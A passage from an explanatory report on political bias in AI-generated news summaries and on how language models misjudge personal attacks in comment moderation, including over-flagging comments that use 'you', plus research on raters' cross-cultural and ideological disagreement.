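The table shows how often the browsers' summaries were more neutral towards Republicans than the original articles were. This happened with 41.2% of articles favourable to the party but only 22.6% of articles hostile to it.

| Coverage | Articles | Edge | Chrome | Comet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable to Republicans | 835 | 53% | 40% | 31% | 41.2% |
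| Hostile to Republicans | 4,203 | 24% | 24% | 20% | 22.6% |
| Favourable to Democrats | 752 | 37% | 38% | 30% | 34.9% |
| Hostile to Democrats | 2,136 | 37% | 33% | 30% | 33.3% |

Xia and colleagues read 20 of the articles with their summaries and suggest that the difference comes at least partly from how the articles express their stance. Praise often depends on positive framing and one-sided quotes, which a summary easily loses, while hostile articles tend to make specific criticisms that a summary has to include. They also found that articles hostile to Republicans usually focused entirely on that criticism, whereas criticism of Democrats was often a side theme in articles that praised Republicans. In the full data, 27% of articles hostile to Democrats also favoured Republicans, while 14% of those hostile to Republicans also favoured Democrats.

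The browsers toned down praise and criticism of Democrats at almost the same rate, although praise should have been toned down more often if it is easier to lose. Side themes could explain this by making criticism of Democrats unusually easy to drop, but the overlap seems too small. Suppose the browsers toned down criticism twice as often when an article also praised the other party. The overlaps of 27% and 14% would then produce a gap of about 2.6 percentage points between criticism of Democrats and criticism of Republicans. To produce the actual gap of 10.7 points, the browsers would have had to tone down about 93% of the mixed articles and 11% of the others.

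The wording of the articles also can't explain the differences between browsers, because all three summarised the same articles. Edge toned down praise of Republicans much more often than Comet did (53% against 31%), but criticism of them only slightly more often (24% against 20%). Edge usually introduced its summaries as "clear, concise", but replaced "concise" with "neutral" in 6.6% of summaries of articles favourable to Republicans and 1.9% of those favourable to Democrats. The researchers acknowledge that Edge may be biased here.

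Chrome and Comet treated praise of the two parties about equally, but toned down criticism of Democrats more often than criticism of Republicans. Events may explain some of this difference, because the articles cover the period of Donald Trump's criminal trial, and a report of a conviction is bad for the defendant even when it is worded calmly. The browsers did change the stance towards Republicans less often in stories about Trump's legal cases. But they still treated favourable and hostile coverage of Republicans differently after the researchers accounted for topic, outlet leaning and article length.

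Rating errors could also contribute. If GPT-5.2 mistook 100 neutral articles for favourable ones and another 100 for hostile ones, these would make up 12% of the articles rated favourable but only 2% of the much larger group rated hostile. Neutral summaries of these articles would then look toned down even though the tone had not changed.

Which side's articles have their slant reduced more often also varies by topic. On immigration, the browsers reduced the slant of 36% of right-leaning articles and 16% of left-leaning ones. On Israel and the Middle East, they reduced the slant of 33% of right-leaning articles and 45% of left-leaning ones. This doesn't look like a simple preference for one party.

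Kennedy and colleagues provide some evidence that models are worse at writing right-leaning summaries than left-leaning ones. They asked models to summarise the same articles with each slant, and had Gemini 3 Pro judge the results. GPT-5 produced the requested slant 89% of the time when asked for a left-leaning summary and 61% when asked for a right-leaning one. Gemini judged most of the failures centrist. But the gap may arise because Gemini is worse at recognising right-leaning text.

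Edge probably treats the parties differently, but the evidence on Chrome and Comet is unclear. For every original article favourable to Republicans, about five were hostile to them. That ratio stayed at about five in Chrome's and Comet's summaries and rose to about seven in Edge's. Researchers could test for bias more directly by swapping the parties and politicians in an article and summarising it again.

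### Combining several articles

When a model combines several articles, it can underrepresent one side's coverage as well as change the tone. *When Bigger Isn't Better* tested this with 13 openly available models on 742 articles about 181 events, each covered by outlets from the left, centre and right. The study concludes that medium-sized models offer the best balance of fairness and efficiency. For each of three model families, the table compares a medium-sized model with the largest one tested. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.

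| Measure | Gemma 3, 12 | Gemma 3, 27 | Llama 3, 8 | Llama 3, 70 | Qwen2.5, 7 | Qwen2.5, 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of neutral sentences (higher is better) | 0.489 | 0.452 | 0.441 | 0.417 | 0.411 | 0.533 |
| Gap between most and least represented leaning (lower is better) | 0.481 | 0.578 | 0.590 | 0.613 | 0.553 | 0.496 |
| Distance from the sources' political mix (lower is better) | 0.540 | 0.517 | 0.413 | 0.420 | 0.470 | 0.589 |
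| Share of names kept (higher is better) | 0.103 | 0.091 | 0.082 | 0.067 | 0.093 | 0.080 |
| Change in sentiment towards the main names (lower is better) | 0.287 | 0.296 | 0.287 | 0.309 | 0.282 | 0.297 |

The medium-sized Llama beats the largest on all five measures, though some of the differences are tiny. The medium-sized Gemma does better on four. The largest Qwen is more neutral and represents the three leanings more equally than the medium-sized one, but strays further from the mix in its sources. These results show that a larger model isn't automatically fairer, but not that medium size is best in general. The study didn't include the much larger commercial models.

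As a side effect, instructions to be fair led the models in all three families to mention fewer of the people, places and organisations in the articles. No instruction did much to preserve an article's sentiment towards the people and organisations it mentioned most.

One result seems to contradict the browser study. When each leaning supplied a third of the articles, centrist content made up only 4% to 22% of the summaries, and right-leaning content was the largest share for most models. The likely reason is that this study rated the summaries with a small classifier trained on political news articles, while Xia and colleagues and Kennedy and colleagues used large general models, which may tend to rate text as centrist. Whether AI summaries appear centrist or polarised will depend heavily on which kind of model rates them until researchers run both kinds on the same summaries and compare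 the results with human readers' ratings.

### Changing only the outlet's name

An outlet's name can influence how a model reads an article as well as whether it selects the article. Park and Kim (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, asked six models to rate articles as left (−1), centre (0) or right (1), first without a source and then under the names of nine outlets. They measured the shift for each article and outlet:

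shift = rating with the name − rating without it

If a model rates an article 0 with no outlet named and 1 with Fox News named as the outlet, the shift is 1. If this happens with 30 of 100 articles and the other ratings stay the same, the average shift is 0.3.

All six models moved towards the named outlet's known leaning. Even invented names such as "Patriot's Chronicle" moved Qwen2.5-72B's ratings to the right, by 0.36 on average, so the model was evidently responding to the words in the name.

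The researchers then had the models summarise 450 articles under different outlet names. In one example, Gemma 2 summarised a report on a speech by Barack Obama. When the report was labelled as HuffPost's, Gemma 2 wrote that Obama had "cast Trump as a threat". It replaced "cast" with "painted" when the label was the BBC, and left the point out when the label was Breitbart.

The overall effect on summaries is less clear. Naming an outlet changed how positively or negatively the summaries described people and organisations, but by similar amounts for left, centre and right outlets. Some of this change is probably noise, because the models chose words with some randomness and their summaries would have varied anyway. A classifier rated the politics of summaries from five models, and only one model's summaries moved steadily from left to right with the outlet's leaning. Four out of five human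 readers noticed differences in stance more often than not, but they read summaries of only ten articles.

The browser study found a similar pattern. Among neutral articles from right-leaning outlets, 9% got right-leaning summaries and 1% got left-leaning ones. For left-leaning outlets, 6% got left-leaning summaries and almost none got right-leaning ones. The outlet may have influenced the browsers, or the articles may have differed in ways the ratings missed.

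Park and Kim reduced the effect on ratings by having GPT-4.1 repeatedly rewrite the prompt until it included instructions to judge specific features of the text. They did not test whether this also helps with summaries.

### Is neutral wording neutral?

People who favour calmer summaries can cite a study of how readers react to emotional news. In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) showed about 180 Americans one of four AI-rewritten versions of the news, with a neutral or extreme tone and balanced or one-sided content. They report that an extreme tone increased negative emotions, lowered trust and made even balanced articles seem more biased. This evidence is weak because each group had only about 45 people and the paper's introduction describes the effects of tone as minimal.

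Critics reply that strong wording can be part of the news. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah, 2025) gives the example of an article that quoted environmental groups' fierce condemnation of an American climate plan. A summary saying the groups "criticized the US plan" would be accurate but would leave out how strongly they objected. Xia and colleagues add that evaluative language can make a journalist's own views easier to spot. A summary that removes the angry words but keeps a one-sided choice of facts might make the bias harder to notice.

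Softening can also change how firmly an article seems to make its case. In Comet's summary, one article argues that blaming Trump for a problem is misleading, while in Edge's it "discusses whether Trump is responsible" and argues that a criticism oversimplifies key facts. Edge's summary still reports the author's objection, but it opens with a question instead of the conclusion Comet's gives.

The disagreement is partly about whether a summary should be faithful to the article or to the facts, which differ when the article exaggerates. If the governor cut the school budget by 1%, "reduced" is better than "gutted". But if inspectors have warned three times that a dam may collapse, "officials have raised concerns about maintenance" understates the danger. A model given only the article often can't determine whether strong language is justified. If it softens everything, it will play down real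 dangers as well as correct exaggerations.

For the same reason, equal rates of softening wouldn't prove that a summariser treats both parties fairly. If one party's articles exaggerate more, a fair summariser should tone them down more often. Equal softening would also favour whichever party had committed more serious misconduct.

Models can keep more of an article's moral language if prompted to. Liscio and colleagues counted the morally charged words that survived when Llama 3 70B summarized 60 articles. An ordinary prompt kept 5.9 on average, and an instruction to preserve the moral framing kept 6.5. When a second model, trained on human labels, first listed the charged words, the summaries kept 8.8, with little change in general quality. Human evaluations also showed a risk that summaries add moral language to neutral passages.

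A summary can quote the groups' strongest phrase and attribute it to them, so readers learn how angry the groups were without the summary endorsing their view. This solves the problem of wording, but the model still has to decide whom to quote and what to put first.

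## How models decide that a comment is a personal attack

A summary can soften a harsh comment, but an agent moderating a discussion can hide it. Programs first learned to recognise personal attacks from comments that people had labelled, and many now use a written definition instead.

### From labelled comments to written definitions

Wikipedia's editors argue on talk pages, which held 63 million comments in the English edition by 2015. For *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) had online workers label 115,737 of these comments. At least ten raters judged whether each comment contained a personal attack or harassment. Most raters saw an attack in 0.9% of randomly sampled comments, and in 16.9% of comments written by users around the time Wikipedia blocked them for personal attacks. The raters agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar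 to kappa that can handle many raters.

The researchers used these labels to train a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories. It predicted raters' verdicts about as well as the pooled judgements of three other raters did. Training it on the share of raters who saw an attack worked better than training it on only the majority's verdict, even for predicting that verdict. But its input didn't include the conversation around each comment.

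Two of the three researchers worked at Jigsaw, a unit of Google. In 2017 Jigsaw launched Perspective, a free service that scores comments for toxicity. It came to handle 500 million requests a day, according to SalesTechStar. Perspective will close on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool. Jigsaw won't help users move to a replacement. On the support site of Discourse, which makes forum software, people who ask what to use instead are advised to switch to language models.

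A language model doesn't need thousands of labelled comments, because the operator can describe in the prompt what it should flag.

### What a definition leaves open

In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) used a typical definition of a personal attack for Wikipedia comments. They told the model to look for an insulting, belittling, threatening or harassing remark aimed at a person. Disagreement, criticism of edits or arguments, and firm but civil language don't count.

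Distinguishing attacks on a person from criticism of their ideas settles the easy cases. *Conversations Gone Awry* (2018), a study of how Wikipedia discussions turn hostile, gives "Are you that big of a coward?" as an example of a personal attack. It classes "Read the previous discussions before bringing up this stupid suggestion again" as uncivil disagreement. In the second comment, "stupid" describes the suggestion, but the person who made it may well feel belittled.

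Sarcasm is difficult to judge because polite words can carry an insult. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested a cheap, fast commercial model on 142,658 news comments. One comment thanked someone for "clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain". The model gave it a 96% probability of being toxic, but only 59% of the raters called it toxic. Across all the comments, the model's uncertainty was almost uncorrelated with the raters' disagreement (−0.04), so an operator couldn't use it to find the comments that people would dispute.

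Distinguishing a personal attack from banter or quotation depends on facts outside the comment. "You idiot" may be affectionate between friends, and a person who reports an insult to a moderator usually has to repeat it. Wulczyn and colleagues let raters mark an attack as quoted but didn't use that information. Slurs that a group has reclaimed raise the same problem. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) found that a moderation model put reclaimed and derogatory uses into largely the same categories.

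More detailed rules do help. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave models different amounts of the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network. Given only the names and short descriptions of the forbidden categories, the models flagged far more posts than human annotators did. Adding rules about scope and exceptions roughly halved the flagging. Even so, when the best model, Gemini 3.5, was tested on a random sample of posts, the annotators judged 45% of the posts it flagged not harmful. Only 2.7% of the sample was harmful, so even a small false-positive rate makes a large share of the flags wrong.

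### The word "you"

Yue and Vance compared models with people on 1.25 million comments from news sites. Usually four raters read each comment, without seeing the comment it replied to. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic or very toxic, which was true of 7.6% of the comments. Claude Haiku 5.5 answered the same question as the raters and flagged 22%.

The table shows the share of acceptable comments that each judge wrongly flagged, by how often the comment contained "you" or a related word such as "your". The single rater is one of a comment's own raters, chosen at random and compared with the majority of the others. Detoxify is an older classifier trained on data from Jigsaw.

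| Judge | No "you" | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5% | 51.5% |
| Detoxify | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| A single rater | 5.9% | 10.0% |

Longer comments contain more pronouns and more chances to offend, but Haiku's rate rose just as clearly among comments of similar length. Haiku's tendency to flag many comments doesn't fully explain the rise either. When Yue and Vance made seven language models flag only as many comments as the raters did, every model still flagged acceptable comments with four or more such pronouns 3.3 to 5.1 times as often as those with none.

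The raters may have missed some real rudeness that the models noticed, but they seem unlikely to have missed enough to explain the rise in false positives. No rater called the comment "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" toxic, but many people would call it an insult, and Haiku's flag seems reasonable. However, Haiku also flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article", and stopped flagging it when "they" replaced "you". Among comments in which no rater had reported anything toxic, insulting or obscene, Haiku's false-positive rate still rose from 8.3% to 42.9%.

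To test whether the pronoun itself causes the flags, the researchers used a fixed rule to change "you" to "they" or "them" in 24,116 comments, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. "You're lecturing a fence post" became "They're lecturing a fence post", and Haiku no longer flagged it as toxic. Haiku's flag rate on acceptable comments fell by 4.8 percentage points for those with one "you", 8.7 points for those with two and 13.0 for those with three. Sonnet's fell by 7.1 to 15.2 points. The reverse edit, from "they" to "you", raised Haiku's flag rate on acceptable comments deep in a thread from 9.8% to 14.6%.

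For comments with four or more of these words, the edit lowered Haiku's rate by 12 points, about a third of the gap between 12.1% and 50.9%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from things that tend to accompany "you", such as disagreeing with or questioning someone. A weakness is that no one rated the edited comments, and an insult about an absent person may really be less of an attack than the same insult said directly to them.

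News comments could be a special case, so Yue and Vance also used four collections of forum comments that raters had checked for something more specific than toxicity. The table shows how many percentage points more often Haiku flagged acceptable comments with "you" than those without it. It gives this difference first for when Haiku was asked about toxicity, then for when it was asked the question that matched the raters' task.

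| Collection | Raters looked for | Asked about toxicity | Asked the matching question |
|---|---|---|---|
| News sites | Toxicity | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| Wikipedia talk pages | Personal attacks | 16.5 | 7.8 |
| Reddit, first collection | Abuse | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Reddit, second collection | Hate speech | 23.7 | 2.9 |
| Gab | Hate speech | 28.4 | 5.9 |

The last column is the better evidence because a rude comment can be toxic without being hate speech, so some of the flags in the column before it were probably correct. On Wikipedia, the written definition of a personal attack halved the gap. In conversations between people and chatbots, Haiku showed no such gap when asked about toxicity.

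All of these texts were in English, so the results can't show how models treat the formal and familiar forms of "you" in other languages. *ToxiFrench* (2025) found that most models overestimate toxicity in French too, but it studied toxicity in general.

### How uneven errors create false patterns

Besides hiding acceptable comments, this bias can make one forum look more hostile than another when the two are equally civil.

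Suppose an advice forum and a film review site each have 1,000 comments, of which 100 are personal attacks. People on the advice forum mostly talk to one another, so 60% of its acceptable comments contain "you". On the review site, where people mostly talk about films, 20% do. A model finds 70 of the 100 attacks on each site. It wrongly flags 30% of acceptable comments with "you" and 10% of those without it.

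| | Advice forum | Review site |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks found | 70 | 70 |
| Acceptable comments with "you", wrongly flagged | 162 of 540 | 54 of 180 |
| Acceptable comments without "you", wrongly flagged | 36 of 360 | 72 of 720 |
| Total flagged | 268 (26.8%) | 196 (19.6%) |

The model counts over a third more attacks on the advice forum, although the true numbers are equal. Its false-positive rate is also higher there, at 22% compared with 14%.

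The general rule follows from how flags arise. Let p be the true share of attacks on a site, T the share of attacks that the model finds and F its false-positive rate. The share of comments it flags is then

r = pT + (1 − p)F

If T and F are the same on sites A and B, the measured gap between them is

r_A − r_B = (T − F)(p_A − p_B)

As long as the model flags attacks more often than acceptable comments, T − F lies between 0 and 1. Errors of this kind can shrink a real difference but can't reverse it or create one from nothing. If instead the sites have the same p but the model's error rates differ between them, the measured gap is

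r_A − r_B = p(T_A − T_B) + (1 − p)(F_A − F_B)

In the example, this is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × (0.22 − 0.14) = 0.072, or 7.2 percentage points, all of it false. Yue and Vance prove that the error in any such comparison splits exactly into three parts: the shrinking, uneven false positives and uneven detection of real attacks.

The researchers compared comments at the top of a thread with replies further down. Replies address someone more often. Among acceptable news comments, 23% of those that start a thread contain "you" or a related word, compared with 61% of those six or more replies down. According to the raters, toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points with each level of depth, but according to Haiku it rises by 0.93 points, so a researcher who relied on Haiku would conclude that arguments get nastier as they go on. Rewriting "you" removed two-thirds of this false rise, and the rise disappeared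 when the researchers compared only comments with the same number of such words.

Showing Haiku the parent comment, the one that a reply answers, made its judgments worse, even though the parent might have explained why the reply says "you". Among replies, the difference between Haiku's trend and the raters' grew from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level. By contrast, in a separate set of 9,903 replies, human raters who saw the parent called only 1.2% toxic, while the original raters, who hadn't seen it, had called 7.2% toxic.

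The pronouns explain less of the problem when the model's input includes both comments. Among replies where at least one of the two comments addressed someone, rewriting both comments removed only a quarter of Haiku's false rise. Perhaps the model treats an argument between two people as a sign of toxicity, whereas people use the parent comment to see that a sharp reply is an ordinary answer.

Instructions didn't fix the bias either, just as telling models not to be biased didn't work for choosing news sources. Adding a statement to the prompt that addressing someone directly is not by itself toxic increased the false rise from 1.24 to 1.50 points per level. Letting Haiku reason at length before answering increased it to 2.07.

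### Why agreement with raters can't rule this out

Before using a model, an operator usually compares its verdicts with raters' verdicts on a sample of comments and calculates kappa. But kappa depends only on how many mistakes the model makes, so it doesn't detect the false patterns caused by which comments the model gets wrong.

Suppose a much better model finds 180 of the 200 attacks on the two sites and wrongly flags only 20 acceptable comments. Its kappa is 0.89, which almost anyone would call excellent. If its mistakes are spread evenly, it flags 10% of the comments on each site, which is the correct rate. If all 20 wrong flags fall on the advice forum and all 20 missed attacks on the review site, it flags 12% and 8%. The advice forum then seems to have 50% more attacks than the review site, although the kappa is the same.

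Yue and Vance calculated the equivalent limits for the news comments. A model with a kappa of 0.9 that flagged as many comments as the raters did could produce anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65.

Those are the extremes that kappa allows, and real models with high agreement usually did better. Classifiers with a kappa of at least 0.6 never showed a rise as a fall or a fall as a rise. The language models' kappas on news comments were only 0.10 to 0.33, compared with 0.43 for a single rater, so a routine check of agreement would have given some warning. But it would have been a poor guide for choosing among the language models. When all seven flagged as many comments as the raters did, the two Claude models agreed with the raters most but also produced the largest false rises.

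A standard statistical correction can also make a false gap larger. It divides the measured gap by T − F to undo the shrinking, which works if error rates are the same everywhere. In the first example, T is 0.70 and F is 0.18 across both sites combined, so the correction turns a false gap of 7.2 points into one of 13.8. On the news comments, it increased Haiku's rising trend from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level.

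Such errors can affect decisions about whole communities. In 74 pairs of news sites, one site was clearly more toxic than the other according to the raters' labels, and Haiku reversed the order in 16 of those pairs. An operator who wants to compare communities therefore needs human labels from each one. Yue and Vance's proposed auditing method is based on the same idea.

### Topics and groups that trigger false alarms

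A model can also flag a harmless comment because of what it associates with the comment. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, first checked how many wrong flags offensive words could explain. They gave GPT-4o about 78,000 comments that people had judged harmless. About 16% of these contained an offensive term, but they accounted for roughly half of the wrong flags. Comments with such a term were therefore about five times as likely to be wrongly flagged as those without one, but the other half of the wrong flags need a different explanation.

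Some of these comments were very short, such as "Yes you are.", which GPT-3.5 Turbo called toxic. A reader has to imagine a context for a comment like that, so the researchers asked each of three models who had probably written it and in what situation. They measured which topics the imagined scene added, and compared the comments the model had wrongly flagged with those it had correctly let through. Debate, conspiracy and politics were among the topics most strongly tied to wrong flags. The link was much weaker for racial groups.

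Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a scene a model invents after its verdict may not be the reason for that verdict. They therefore ran a more direct test on 5,000 harmless comments, adding a line before each to say that the comment came from a discussion about a certain topic. The table shows how many percentage points the false-positive rate changed compared with a line that named no particular topic.

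| Topic named | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | +0.26 | +0.90 | +0.60 |
| Democrats | 0.00 | +0.38 | +0.18 |
| Republicans | +0.16 | +1.16 | +1.06 |

The comments were identical, so the topic must have caused the changes. Mentioning Republicans led to more wrong flags than mentioning Democrats in all three models, though the difference for GPT-4 Turbo is too small to mean much. The topic also had a far smaller effect than the word "you". Naming the topic added at most about 12 wrong flags per 1,000 comments, while a single "you" added nearly 50 for Haiku. This comparison is rough because the models are different.

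A model's verdict can also depend on who seems to be speaking. When Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks Matters*, added signs of the speaker's ethnicity to texts, models changed some of their hate speech verdicts, more often for some ethnicities than for others. Larger models changed their verdicts less often.

### Different models, different verdicts

Models differ in their associations and in their threshold for rudeness, so whether a comment stays up can depend on which model the operator chose. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million sentences, built from templates so that the same statement could be made about each of 125 groups. For hostile sentences about "woke people", the average score ranged from 0.417 with OpenAI's moderation tool to 0.943 with Mistral's.

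Scores like these exaggerate some disagreements and hide others, because the systems use different scales. OpenAI's tool seems to flag anything above about 0.40 and Mistral's anything above about 0.63, so if both gave a comment a score of 0.5, only OpenAI's would flag it.

Scores differed most clearly for friendly sentences that contained a slur, such as one that used the slur to name a group and called everyone in it great. For slurs against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored these sentences from 0.855 to 0.998, while OpenAI's moderation tool scored them from 0.018 to 0.142. Claude evidently treated the word as harmful whatever the sentence said, while OpenAI's tool gave more weight to the friendly message. Claude's approach will block people who use a reclaimed slur among themselves, while OpenAI's will let through people who use a compliment as an excuse to use the slur.

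These were artificial sentences about groups, and the systems date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show how often current models disagree about personal attacks on real forums. Newer models seem about equally good at recognizing toxic comments. Yadav gave 14 recent models the same 56 news comments. The models would score a comment that most raters called toxic higher than one that they didn't between 84% and 91% of the time.

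Models that rank comments about equally well can still flag very different shares of them. In Yue and Vance's data, Haiku flagged 22% of the news comments, while a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, flagged 57% when asked the same question. The two must therefore have disagreed on at least a third of the comments.

Models built for safety can also flag harmless posts. Majumdar and colleagues collected 1,000 posts from verified organisations, such as news outlets and universities, in which human annotators found nothing harmful. Llama Guard 4, a safety model from Meta, flagged 15% of them under its own rules and 4% under Bluesky's. The general-purpose model it was built from flagged 2%.

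Models can disagree about mild rudeness even when given the same detailed policy. Majumdar and colleagues compared Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, which usually chose the same label. When they didn't, Gemma often labeled a post rude and Qwen labeled it safe. Gemma tended to cite the policy's definition of rudeness, and Qwen the exceptions to it. Two of the researchers independently judged which model had made the better decision in these cases, and they agreed only 40% of the time. They saw each post without the surrounding conversation, which might have settled some cases. Others probably have no answer that everyone would accept, because people from different groups also disagree about what counts as rude.

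## How the line between criticism and attack moves between groups, countries and forums

People can understand every word of a comment and still disagree about whether it is an attack. Politeness theory, which the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson developed in the 1970s, helps explain why. In this theory, everyone has a public standing, called face, and wants others to approve of them and not push them around. Criticism, orders and refusals all threaten face. How serious the threat is depends on how close the two people are, how much power one has over the other, and how serious their culture considers that kind of act to be. A remark seems rude when the speaker softens it less than the listener expects.

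"Your plan won't work" may be ordinary in a team that is used to blunt criticism, and humiliating in one where people raise objections in private. Models that wrongly flag comments containing "you" will probably make more mistakes in the blunt team. Close friends can swear at each other because neither doubts the other's respect, but the same words from a stranger are an attack. Similarly, members of a group can use a reclaimed slur among themselves, but the same word from an outsider is an attack, and a moderator often can't see whether the speaker belongs to the group.

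Korean and Japanese speakers show respect through their choice of words and verb endings. A Korean who addresses a stranger in the familiar style may insult them without using a rude word, and an English translation usually hides this.

The theory fits religious insults less well, because a joke about a prophet may not be aimed at anyone in the discussion. A moderator who looks only for remarks aimed at participants would let it through, although some believers would find it worse than an insult to themselves.

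### Raters in 21 countries

In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions to measure how much judgements of offensiveness vary around the world. Each person rated 40 English comments on a five-point scale from not offensive at all to extremely offensive. At least three people from each region rated each of the 4,554 comments.

The regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned a group defined by religion, gender or sexual orientation. One such comment, which compared same-sex marriage with theft, asked whether growing American support for abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. Most raters from Arab countries, the Indian cultural sphere, Latin America and North America called it offensive, while most from Oceania, Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa, and China and its neighbours did not. The ratings don't show why.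 Some people may have objected to the religious message, and others to the comparison with theft.

Splits like this are weak evidence of cultural difference, because three raters is a very small sample and the researchers deliberately chose many disputed comments. If everyone had a 50% chance of calling a comment offensive, the majorities in two regions would still disagree half the time.

A better test is whether people agree more with others from their own region than with people from elsewhere. In most regions they did, but only slightly. The difference was largest in sub-Saharan Africa, where agreement was 0.14 within the region and 0.10 with people outside it, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Raters from China and its neighbours agreed no more with one another than with everyone else. Knowing a person's region therefore helps to predict what they will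 find offensive, but people from the same region still disagree a great deal.

Davani and colleagues also asked people about their moral values, such as loyalty and respect for authority, and sorted them into six groups by their answers. Members of one group agreed with each other in their ratings more than people from any single region did, while members of another agreed less than a random group would. Shared values seem to matter more than geography for some people, but not for everyone.

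### The same language in five countries

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, compared how raters label hate speech in five countries where English is an official or main language. They collected 1,580 posts, including 600 found by searching Reddit and YouTube for words that people in Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa had named as hateful. Five raters from each of these countries and five from the United States labelled every post as hate or not, and the majority decided each country's label.

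The labels from all five countries matched for only 56.2% of the posts. Labels from Australia and Britain matched most often (83.7%), and those from Singapore and South Africa least often (74.0%). The average for all pairs of countries was 78.8%.

To check how much of this disagreement would occur regardless of nationality, the researchers repeatedly drew two random groups of five from each post's 25 labels and compared their majorities. The random groups disagreed on about 19% of the posts, compared with 21% for an average pair of countries and 26% for Singapore and South Africa. This 19% hardly varied between draws, so the effect of nationality is real, but most of the disagreement between countries seems to come from differences between individuals.

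Two of the researchers read 400 of the disputed posts to find out what people disagreed about. The most common cause was sarcasm, followed by the raters' own views on divisive topics and by swearing. Some disagreements probably came from missing knowledge. One British post used a slur for Travellers, and raters in every country except Australia labelled the post as hate. The Australians may not have known the word. Explaining it would settle that kind of disagreement, but not one between people who know what a swear word means and differ about how bad it is.

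### How a rater's beliefs predict the label

Differences within one country can be large too. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts, five in each of three categories: racist towards Black people, written in African American English, or containing swear words not aimed at anyone. The raters then answered questions about their beliefs. The table shows how some of these beliefs correlated with how racist the raters found the five racist posts.

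| Rater's belief or attitude | Correlation with racism rating |
|---|---|
| Denies racial inequality or resents minorities | −0.57 |
| Thinks hate speech harms its targets | 0.53 |
| Thinks offensive speech should be unrestricted | −0.47 |
| Is politically conservative | −0.44 |
| Cares about others' well-being | 0.44 |
| Is empathetic | 0.29 |

The raters' own race mattered much less. Black raters gave the racist posts an average offensiveness score of 3.85 out of 5, and white raters gave them 3.59. The two groups' ratings of how racist the posts were did not differ by a statistically significant amount. A company that recruits raters of different races but similar opinions may therefore miss most of the disagreement.

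The strongest correlation results partly from the method. One of the posts complained about not getting government benefits "just for being white", and the belief scale measures much the same kind of resentment. People who agree with a statement are less likely to call it racist. The result is no less important for moderation, because raters who agree with a post will still label it as acceptable.

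In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters for each post. Raters who scored higher on the racist beliefs scale again found the racist posts less offensive. Across the two studies, raters who were more conservative also tended to find posts in African American English more offensive, and conservative and traditionalist raters were stricter about swearing. The same people could be lenient about one kind of post and strict about another, so no group was more sensitive to every kind of post.

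Sap and colleagues then compared the ratings with scores from Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity service. For racist posts, Perspective's scores were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on the racist beliefs scale, a group few operators would deliberately choose as their standard.

### African American English, then and now

Research published in 2019, including an earlier paper by Sap, had already found that toxicity classifiers often wrongly flagged posts in African American English. Much of the bias came from the labels used in training. That paper also found that raters were less likely to call a post offensive when told it was probably in this dialect, so some had apparently mistaken an unfamiliar way of speaking for rudeness.

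Current language models don't depend on one set of labelled comments, so the old result may not apply to them. The newer evidence is less direct. Mire and colleagues found that the reward models they tested were less accurate on texts in the dialect, and Malik and colleagues found that signs of a speaker's ethnicity changed some hate speech verdicts.

These results suggest that models may still misjudge the dialect, but they do not show how often models would hide a harmless comment written in it. Researchers could measure this by asking people who speak both varieties to write the same comments in each, then comparing the false-positive rates. The writers would need to check that both versions were equally polite, since changing the dialect can also change the tone.

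### Whose labels models match

Lee and colleagues also had GPT-4 label the posts, first without mentioning a country and then with a question about whether the post was hate speech in a particular country. The table shows how often GPT-4's labels matched each country's.

| Country | No country named | That country named |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 80.6% | 80.3% |
| Britain | 79.7% | 79.7% |
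| Australia | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| South Africa | 78.0% | 77.4% |
| Singapore | 74.7% | 73.3% |

By default, GPT-4 was closest to the American raters and furthest from the Singaporean ones. The gap remained for posts on which all five of a country's raters agreed, where GPT-4 matched 95% of the labels for the United States and 87% for Singapore. The gap is therefore not fully explained by the Singaporean raters agreeing less with one another.

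Naming the country changed 6.5% to 8% of the model's answers but brought them no closer to local opinion. The model dates from 2023, and GPT-3.5 was slightly closer to British than to American labels, so the results don't show that every model leans towards the United States.

Naming a group of people instead of a country has worked somewhat better. Atil, Passonneau and Mehrabi (2026), in *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling*, tested eight open models on posts that people of different races and genders had rated. They compared an ordinary prompt with three that tried to reproduce a group's view:

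- a persona prompt, which asked the model to imagine being, for example, a Black woman
- the same kind of prompt after another model had repeatedly revised it to raise its accuracy
- a description of the group's values, which a model had written from 14 posts that members of the group had labelled

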